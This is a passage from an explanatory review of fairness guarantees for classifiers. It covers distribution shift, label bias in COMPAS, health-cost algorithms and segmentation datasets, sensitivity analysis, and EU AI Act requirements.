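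Chen and colleagues applied their bounds to about 1.6 million such records, with men and women as the groups. A statistical test indicated that differences between states were closer to covariate shift and changes between 2014 and 2018 were closer to label shift, although neither assumption held exactly. The label-shift bound overestimated the change over time but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the bound on the demographic parity gap was useful only at some of the classifier's acceptance thresholds.

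*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) tests a guarantee about individuals. It counts a neural network as treating a person fairly if the output hardly changes for similar people, who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender or in features correlated with it. The violation for one person is the largest such change. The certificate limits the average violation in every population within a Wasserstein radius γ of the original.

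To compute an upper bound on the worst violation, the method encloses all the people similar to a given person in a box and computes the range of outputs the network could produce for that box. It then enlarges the boxes to allow for the shift, dividing the permitted movement among people to make the average violation as large as possible. A separate search changes people's features to find an actual bad case, which gives a lower bound.

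Wicker and colleagues trained networks on data from California and tested them on data from other states. They estimated the Wasserstein distances between states' data and chose radii from the upper end of the range, 0.15 for predicting employment and 0.4 for predicting health insurance coverage. The lower bound closely tracked the worst unfairness observed in any state. The upper bound, which is the guarantee, was higher but reasonably close, especially for networks trained to satisfy it. The comparison is slightly indirect because the "observed" values were upper bounds computed on each state's data.

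Ordinary training gave no useful guarantee. The table compares upper bounds at a radius of 0.1 for networks that only omitted gender and networks trained to lower the bound. A bound of 1 guarantees nothing.

| Task | Accuracy, gender omitted | Bound | Accuracy, trained for the bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 82.0% | 1.000 | 72.5% | 0.042 |
| Employment | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.4% | 0.067 |
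| Health insurance | 72.1% | 1.000 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

Accuracy was therefore 4 to 10 points lower with the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on which people count as similar. A network that rejects everyone from the distrusted college could pass if the similarity measure treats choice of college as a real difference between applicants.

### Labels that are wrong in both populations

All these distances are measured from the recorded data. If recruiters mislabel the same kind of applicant two years in a row, the records for both years can be identical, so the distance between them is zero even though both are wrong.

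Judged by the labels in the hiring file, the firm's classifier misclassifies none of the minority applicants labelled suitable, 8.3 percent of those labelled unsuitable and 10 percent of each majority subpopulation. Under sensitive shifting, Kang and colleagues' bound is an average of these four rates, so it can't exceed 10 percent at any radius. Yet the classifier rejects 30 percent of the minority applicants who are truly suitable. A test on next year's records would seem to confirm the certificate, because the same recruiters would have labelled those records.

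Whether a larger radius could include the correct labels depends on which changes the certificate allows. Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite distance to any change of label or group, which they describe as "absolute trust in their values", so no radius is large enough. Under general shifting, labels can change, and the correctly labelled population is at most 0.11 from the file in Hellinger distance. But Kang and colleagues' certificate still excludes this population because its base rates are unequal. Without the requirement of equal base rates, a radius of 0.11 would cover it, but the certificate would then allow an error rate of about 20.5 percent when the true rate is 10.8 percent. The firm would also have to know how biased its labels were to choose that radius.

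Another approach is to guarantee a property that doesn't involve labels. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider an organisation that converts people's records into numerical summaries, called representations, for others to use. They want every classifier built on these representations to have a demographic parity gap of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data. Their method, FRG, uses one part of the data to train a representation, and trains an adversary to infer people's groups from that representation. The adversary that infers groups best also produces the largest possible gap. FRG measures this gap on held-out records, calculates a confidence interval, and releases the representation only if the whole interval lies within ε. Otherwise it reports that it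 found no solution.

In tests on Adult, on a health insurance dataset and on Californian census records, FRG kept the gap within the chosen limit in at least 90 percent of trials, as intended for δ = 0.1, and it returned a solution at least 90 percent of the time. The proof assumes a perfect adversary, but the adversary used in practice is a trained model, and a stronger one might find a larger gap. The guarantee holds under any change in the labels, including biased labels, because it never uses them. Luo and colleagues leave changes in features or groups to future work.

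However, because demographic parity ignores labels, a classifier can have a demographic parity gap of zero and an equal opportunity gap of any size, as Rivas and Frank (2026) prove in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. For example, if half of each group is suitable, a classifier can invite all the suitable people in one group and all the unsuitable people in the other. It then invites half of each group, but its equal opportunity gap is 100 percentage points.

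In their experiments on Adult, an attacker could shift numerical features of the people being classified, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows how logistic regression performed under this attack. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people with positive labels and the accuracy for people with negative labels.

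| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 14.0 points |
| On attacked records | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 16.1 points |
| On attacked records, with a parity limit | 67.3% | 9.2 points | −2.7 points |

Without an attack, ordinary training produced a demographic parity gap of 19.0 points, so training on attacked records prevented most of the damage but left the original gap in place. The parity limit halved that gap and reversed which sex had the higher true positive rate. Rivas and Frank state that these results are not certificates. Their attack aimed to cause errors rather than unfairness, so an attacker who targeted the gap directly might widen it further.

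### Choosing a radius and checking it

A distributional certificate applies only if the new population lies within the radius, and the proof doesn't determine what that radius should be. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the trade-off for learners that minimise their worst-case loss. A radius that is too small excludes the population the learner will be used on, while one that is too large reduces performance by guarding against populations that will never occur.

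According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), many methods choose the radius heuristically or even arbitrarily because the size of the shift is generally unknown. That paper proposes simulating a shift within the training data by ordering each group's records by similarity and holding out the 20% at one end, then the 20% at the other. It picks the radius that gives the smallest groups the highest accuracy on the held-out records. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead calculates the radius from the probability that each feature will change, which the user estimates from past data or expert judgement. Both approaches work only if the future shift resembles those in the data or those the experts expect.

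Sampling error is easier to handle. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, for large enough N, the worst-case gap computed from N records with a radius proportional to 1/√N covers the gap in the population those records came from. In 10,000 trials on home equity credit applications, each with 1,000 records and a radius of 0.01, the worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap on the full dataset. But this radius accounts only for sampling error, and any later change in the population needs a further allowance.

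Once the classifier is in use, a firm can compare new applicants' features with those of earlier applicants and may find that the radius was too small. Even a successful check may not show that the radius is large enough. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects a radius by testing how often the worst-case loss covers the average loss in batches of data, and cautions that covering these averages doesn't mean the radius contains the whole population.

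The firm also can't tell from features alone whether the labels have changed or were wrong from the start. It could tell if it had verified labels for enough of the new applicants, but then it could measure the classifier's equal opportunity gap directly and would no longer need the certificate to estimate it.

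## Real datasets whose labels are biased

Guarantees against corrupted training data require a limit on the share of records that are wrong. The invented hiring file was built with 1.2 percent of its records wrong. For real records, someone has to estimate that share, and the estimate depends on what the labels are supposed to measure. Researchers have studied this problem closely for arrest records and health care costs.

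### Arrests in place of offences

The labels in COMPAS record whether the police arrested a defendant again within two years. Judges want to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but arrests depend on policing as well as on behaviour. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, review the evidence on how policing affects arrests. Unequal policing does not seem to be a major factor in arrests for violent crime, although few studies have looked. It probably is a major factor in drug arrests. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

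Nobody knows how many offences went unrecorded, so Fogliato and colleagues used sensitivity analysis to examine how conclusions about COMPAS would change under different assumed numbers. They assume that some defendants reoffended without being caught, that nobody was arrested for a crime they had not committed, and that all the hidden reoffenders are White. The analysis can still apply when some hidden reoffenders are Black, because the hidden share can stand for the difference between the shares among White and Black defendants.

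The police rearrested about 39 percent of the White defendants. COMPAS had rated 48 percent of those rearrested as low risk (the false negative rate) and 23 percent of the other White defendants as high risk (the false positive rate). Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, so ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against them. A common reply is that the error rates differ only because Black defendants reoffend more often, but this would be false if 12 percent of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, who reoffended without being rearrested, because both groups would then reoffend equally often. The table applies the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues to 1,000 White defendants, of whom 120 are hidden reoffenders.

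| How COMPAS rated the hidden reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden reoffenders | 23% | 48% |
| All low risk | 29% | 60% |
| Same mix as the rearrested | 16% | 48% |
| All high risk | 4% | 37% |

The racial disparity in false positive rates narrows only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23 percent of the hidden reoffenders as high risk, and the disparity in false negative rates narrows only if that share exceeded 52 percent. These conditions can't both hold, so equal offending rates would not make both disparities disappear, and they could make either one worse.

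Defenders of COMPAS relied on calibration, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score were rearrested about equally often. The data passed a standard statistical test of calibration. But COMPAS would fail that test if just 20 White defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 were hidden reoffenders, people who reoffended but were not rearrested. That is 0.3 percent of the 7,214 people in the two-year dataset. If hidden reoffenders could number at most a tenth of the known ones at each score, it would take 30. On a different test, COMPAS could fail with a hidden share of 4 percent among White defendants, depending on the hidden reoffenders' scores, and would fail at 7 percent whatever their scores.

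Biased labels can also make a tool look unfair when it isn't. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate White offenders' risk. The score would be calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders had reoffended without being arrested, that is, if police had missed 6.9 percent of White reoffenders.

In COMPAS, a hidden share of 12 percent means the labels miss 24 percent of White reoffenders (120 of every 510). By the earlier calculation for errors in one direction, a certificate against the malicious adversary would have to allow a corruption rate of at least 24 percent to cover these missing labels. Konstantinov and Lampert's bound guarantees nothing at that rate, and the decision-tree certificates covered few COMPAS decisions even at 1 percent.

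### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems use software to choose patients for extra-care programmes for people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used tool with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The tool predicts a patient's medical costs for the year from the previous year's insurance claims, and it does not use race. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme.

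At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The difference came from the label. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They suggest practical obstacles to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system as possible reasons. The score showed little bias as a prediction of costs: in the top 5 percent of scores, later care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

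To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The corruption rate depends on what the labels are taken to record. If they record spending, they could all be correct, and the rate would be zero. If they are meant to record need, a great many are off by some amount, but the adversary models count wrong labels without measuring how wrong each one is. A yes-or-no label, such as whether a patient is among the 3 percent who most need the programme, would fit the models better. The simulation replaced about 29 percent of the selected patients, which changes the decision for 1.7 percent of all patients. If yes-or-no labels differed in the same way, a corruption rate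 of 1.7 percent would be enough to cut the Black share of selected patients from 46.5 to 17.7 percent.

The rate also depends on which measure of need counts as correct. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, one to predict total costs, one to predict avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up. All three did reasonably well at predicting each of the three outcomes. But Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was chronic conditions.

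A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, found that a small sample can help with this choice. It compared the same three kinds of label on 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, to find which distorts need least. Such a comparison can rank the labels a hospital has, but it can't measure how far the best one is from actual need.

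### Why the records do not reveal the rate

Analysing the biased records more carefully does not solve the problem, because different combinations of true behaviour and bias produce the same records. In COMPAS, the police rearrested about 39 of every 100 White defendants and 51 of every 100 Black defendants. At least four histories fit these numbers:

| What happened | White reoffenders per 100 | Black reoffenders per 100 | Wrong labels, White | Wrong labels, Black |
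|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label is correct | 39 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| The police missed some White reoffenders | 51 | 51 | 12 | 0 |
| The police missed reoffenders in both groups | 60 | 60 | 21 | 9 |
| The police arrested innocent Black people | 39 | 39 | 0 | 12 |

The four histories can match in every feature, group and arrest because they differ only in what nobody recorded, so more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the groups were equally large, the share of wrong labels would be 0, 6, 15 or 6 percent, depending on the history. An analyst who knew the share was 6 percent still would not know whether to add positive labels for White defendants or remove them for Black defendants.

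Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, make the same point about causal models in general. Many models can fit the same dataset, so researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. They could, for example, show health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group, and compare the recommended treatments. Kusner and Loftus caution that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a complex characteristic are as easy to change as a name. The experiments also measure how people decide now, which may differ from how they decided when they produced the labels.

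Konstantinov and Lampert suggest verifying a small random sample, which works when an auditor can find out the correct labels. The hiring firm could ask independent experts to reassess 500 applications, but an auditor of COMPAS would have to discover which defendants had committed crimes that the police never linked to them. Fogliato and colleagues suggest drawing on surveys in which people report their own offences and on research into wrongful arrests and convictions. These sources can narrow the range of plausible rates, but they do not correct individual labels in the dataset.

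### Tests that share the bias

Developers normally test a classifier on records they kept out of training. If those records come from the same source as the training data, they have the same bias, and the test results can be wrong about how fair the classifier is and whether it is improving.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, measured this effect with 30,000 photographs of faces. They trained neural networks to mark which pixels belong to the face, a task called segmentation. They shrank the reference outlines for a growing share of the women and left the men's unchanged. They scored each prediction by dividing the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines by the total area covered by either. The table gives the difference between the men's and women's average scores, in percentage points.

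| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with the biased outlines | Gap measured with the correct outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |

The network had become slightly fairer when measured against the biased outlines, but the true gap had tripled. The likely explanation is that at 50 percent the network still drew outlines of nearly the right size, which did not match the half of the women's reference outlines that were too small. At 75 percent it had learned to draw small outlines for women, which matched most of the references.

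The direction of a biased test's error is therefore unpredictable. The test overstated the gap at 50 percent and understated it at 75 percent. When the researchers enlarged half of the women's outlines instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap was 1.7. A developer who chose between classifiers by the measured gap could easily pick the less fair one.

Parikh and colleagues also tried to detect the bias without correct outlines. Their audit trains a network on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and counts the pixels where the network's confident prediction differs from the given outline. For men, the suspected error rate stayed at about 3 percent. For women, it rose from 3.1 percent when no outlines were shrunken to 9.3 percent when a quarter were and 15.0 percent when half were. The audit also identified the direction of the errors. But its signals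 weakened when all the women's outlines were too small, because the network had learned the small outlines as correct.

Such an audit would probably fail on the hiring file for the same reason, because a model trained on that file would learn to reject everyone from the distrusted college. The audit can also raise false alarms. On photographs of skin lesions, it flagged 13.9 percent of the marked area as possible errors for people with lighter skin and 27.2 percent for people with darker skin, before the researchers added any bias. The labels for darker skin may be worse, or the lesions may be harder to outline.

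Knowing which group has the better labels helps a lot. Parikh and colleagues trained a network to learn a separate outlining style for each group, then used the men's style for everyone. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, this cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, while standard fairness constraints left it between 5.6 and 5.8. When all of the women's outlines were shrunk, it cut the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. The method could spread the bias if the wrong group is chosen as the reference or if both groups have biased labels.

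Sometimes the labels of rejected people are missing. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that an equal opportunity gap measured only on accepted people is always zero. Suppose each of two groups includes 100 people who would repay, and the bank accepts 50 of them in one group and 90 in the other. The true positive rates are 50 and 90 percent, a gap of 40 points. But if the bank measures only the people it accepted, the rate is 100 percent in both groups, because the sample includes no one it rejected.

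The bank could use a model to predict the missing labels, but the model's errors would affect the measured gap. If the model predicts that ten of the rejected people in each group would have repaid, the measured rates are 50 in 60 and 90 in 100, and the gap appears to be 7 points. Valdrighi and colleagues give conditions on the measured gap and the prediction errors that together limit the true gap. Nobody has seen the rejected people's labels, so the bank has to estimate the errors from similar people it accepted, for instance under an earlier policy.

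### How little bias can overturn an assessment

An auditor who can't determine the corruption rate can still calculate how high it would have to be to change a conclusion. In the hiring file, the classifier invites all 280 minority applicants labelled suitable and 90 percent of the majority applicants labelled suitable, so it seems to favour the minority by 10 points. If k of the rejected minority applicants were also suitable, the minority's true positive rate would be

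280 / (280 + k).

With k = 32, the rate falls just below 90 percent, and the classifier favours the majority. So 32 wrong labels in 10,000 (0.32 percent) are enough to reverse the finding.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automate calculations of this kind. The only data their tool needs are each person's group, recorded label and decision. The user draws a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which others, and sets a limit on the bias, such as at most 5 percent wrong labels. A solver then searches for the smallest and largest values a fairness measure could take in any population that fits the graph, the limit and the recorded data. If the solver stops early, its bounds are wider than necessary but still valid.

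The tool can handle wrong labels, people missing from the data, and what Fawkes and colleagues call extra-classificatory policies, which are other decisions by the same organisation that influence the outcome. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers higher interest makes them less likely to repay. The researchers reviewed standard fairness datasets that relate to a real decision and found at least one of these three problems in every dataset and all three in about 60 percent.

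They then trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets, using three types of model and six fairness constraints. On Adult, they took a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds and assumed that up to 5 percent of labels were wrong and up to 5 percent of the population was missing. The upper bound on its equalized odds gap reached the maximum possible value, so the assessment guaranteed nothing. Across the datasets, demographic parity was the least fragile measure, as expected, because it ignores labels. Predictive parity was the most fragile, with equal opportunity and equalized odds in between.

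These are worst-case bounds, and additional assumptions can narrow them a great deal. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced the COMPAS bounds of Fogliato and colleagues, then assumed that, within each group, whether the police catch a reoffender does not depend on that person's COMPAS score. The true false negative rate then equals the recorded one, however many reoffenders are hidden. Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem relies on the same fact. But the assumption would be wrong if, for example, the police watched people with long criminal records more closely, since those people also tend to get high scores. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise analysts to begin with as few assumptions as possible, so that they can see which ones produce a reassuring result.

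Sensitivity analysis tests one finished classifier against the recorded data, whereas certificates for learners cover every distribution. The analysis can therefore use the actual counts and report a threshold, like the 32 labels above, even if nobody knows the true rate. The auditor still has to judge whether that many labels could plausibly be wrong. For example, 32 mistaken rejections would hardly be surprising at a hiring firm with 1,000 minority applicants.

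### What biased labels do to a trained classifier

The calculations above take the classifier as given, but biased labels also change which classifier training produces. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, changed 20, 80 or 100 percent of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, left the test labels unchanged, and used no fairness constraints. The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points for five of their eight comparisons. The last column gives the AUC of a model that predicts people's groups from their other features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

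| Dataset | Groups compared | No flips | 20% | 80% | 100% | AUC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women and men | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays | Women and men | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| German credit | Aged up to 25 and older | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Employment | Other ethnicities and White | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS | Black and White | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

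Only 11 percent of the women in the Adult dataset have high incomes, and women make up about a third of the records. Flipping 20 percent of the women's positive labels therefore corrupts 0.7 percent of all labels, but it raises the gap from 8 to 21 points.

The effect depends on whether the features reveal a person's group. In Adult and the X-rays they do, so the classifier learns to give fewer positive decisions to women, and the men's true positive rate hardly changes. In COMPAS and the employment data the features reveal less, so the classifier gives fewer positive decisions to both groups. Both true positive rates fall, which keeps the gap between them small. The small gap therefore doesn't show that the bias did little harm.

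In these experiments, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training entirely made little difference to the gap in most datasets. When 20 percent of the group's positive labels were wrong, the gap was smaller without the group's records in six of the eight comparisons, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Collecting more data about disadvantaged groups is a common recommendation, but Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding records without checking their labels can do more harm than good.

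Their test labels are the original ones, which they call unbiased only in the sense that nobody altered them for the experiment. In COMPAS, these labels still record arrests. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding bias to whatever bias the labels already had.

### Datasets with two sets of labels

To test whether a method corrects real bias, researchers need both biased and accurate labels for the same people. Most studies simulate one or the other. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*, took real datasets with little discrimination and added controlled amounts of label and selection bias. They found that how well a fairness method works depends on the type of bias and on other characteristics of the dataset.

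Simulated bias is usually simpler than real bias, so it can favour methods whose assumptions match the simulation. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, therefore presented a dataset with one set of labels that reflects what people deserved and another from human decision-makers who were biased against men. Their later paper, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), argues that simulations are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions.

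The student records that Adriaensen and colleagues used also have two sets of labels, the real exam results and biased predictions. Their method beat the other bias corrections when judged by the exam results, but not by the predictions.

This reversal matters for the widely held view that making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. Studies usually measure accuracy as agreement with the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, a classifier that corrects the bias scores lower for doing so. In the earlier example, where half of the suitable minority applicants were mislabelled, rejecting every minority applicant agreed with the recorded labels more often than the best classifier did, although it caused twice as many true errors. Some of the reported loss of accuracy may therefore come from the test labels. It is hard to tell how much, because few datasets have a second set of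 labels.

### Whether a correct label exists

Even exam results are only one measure of what students know. Some critics argue that for many decisions no correct label exists, so a corruption rate has no meaning. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued in 2021 that qualities such as creditworthiness can't be observed directly, so people infer them from things they can measure, using assumptions that may be wrong. Sorelle Friedler and colleagues had argued in 2016 that different assumptions about how recorded data relate to such qualities justify different and sometimes incompatible notions of fairness.

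Fawkes and colleagues apply this argument to a firm that trains a hiring program on performance reviews. The firm wants to predict "employee quality", which they describe as multifaceted and socially constructed. Reviews are often discriminatory, but there is no perfect review to compare them with. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly write that there is no single, precise way to measure health.

The problem remains even when the label is a definite event. Suppose a borrower would repay a loan at 5 percent interest but default at 15 percent. If the bank charges 15 percent, the recorded default is accurate, but whether the borrower was creditworthy depends on the bank's pricing. The choice of population raises a similar problem. If women don't apply to a firm because they know it discriminates, its classifier can be perfectly fair to those who do apply, but the clean distribution would be quite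 different if it included the women who stayed away.

Defenders of certificates can reply that a certificate's guarantee is conditional on its assumptions. To use one, a firm has to say what it means by a correct label and how many labels it believes are wrong, and others can then challenge both claims. A hospital that declared next year's costs to be the correct measure of need would invite the objection that Obermeyer and colleagues raised, which it might not face if it reported only that its model was fair and accurate.

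This reply works well for reoffending, where a person either committed a crime or did not, even if nobody can find out. It is weaker for suitability or employee quality. If two reasonable experts would label a tenth of the applicants differently, the firm has to choose between them before it can claim that 1 percent of its labels are wrong. It could instead calculate the guarantee under each expert's definition and report the worse result, but with that much disagreement, most of the bounds above would be vacuous under at least one definition.

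### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, lending and law enforcement, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors. The Act sets no limit comparable to a corruption rate, such as a maximum share of wrong labels, and no maximum gap between groups. Ceccon and colleagues note that it doesn't define how providers should carry out these duties.

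An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety rules.

The Act also requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. The developer of a tool like COMPAS would have to state whether its labels stand for arrests or offences. If they stand for offences, the Act gives no figure for how far arrests and offences may differ.
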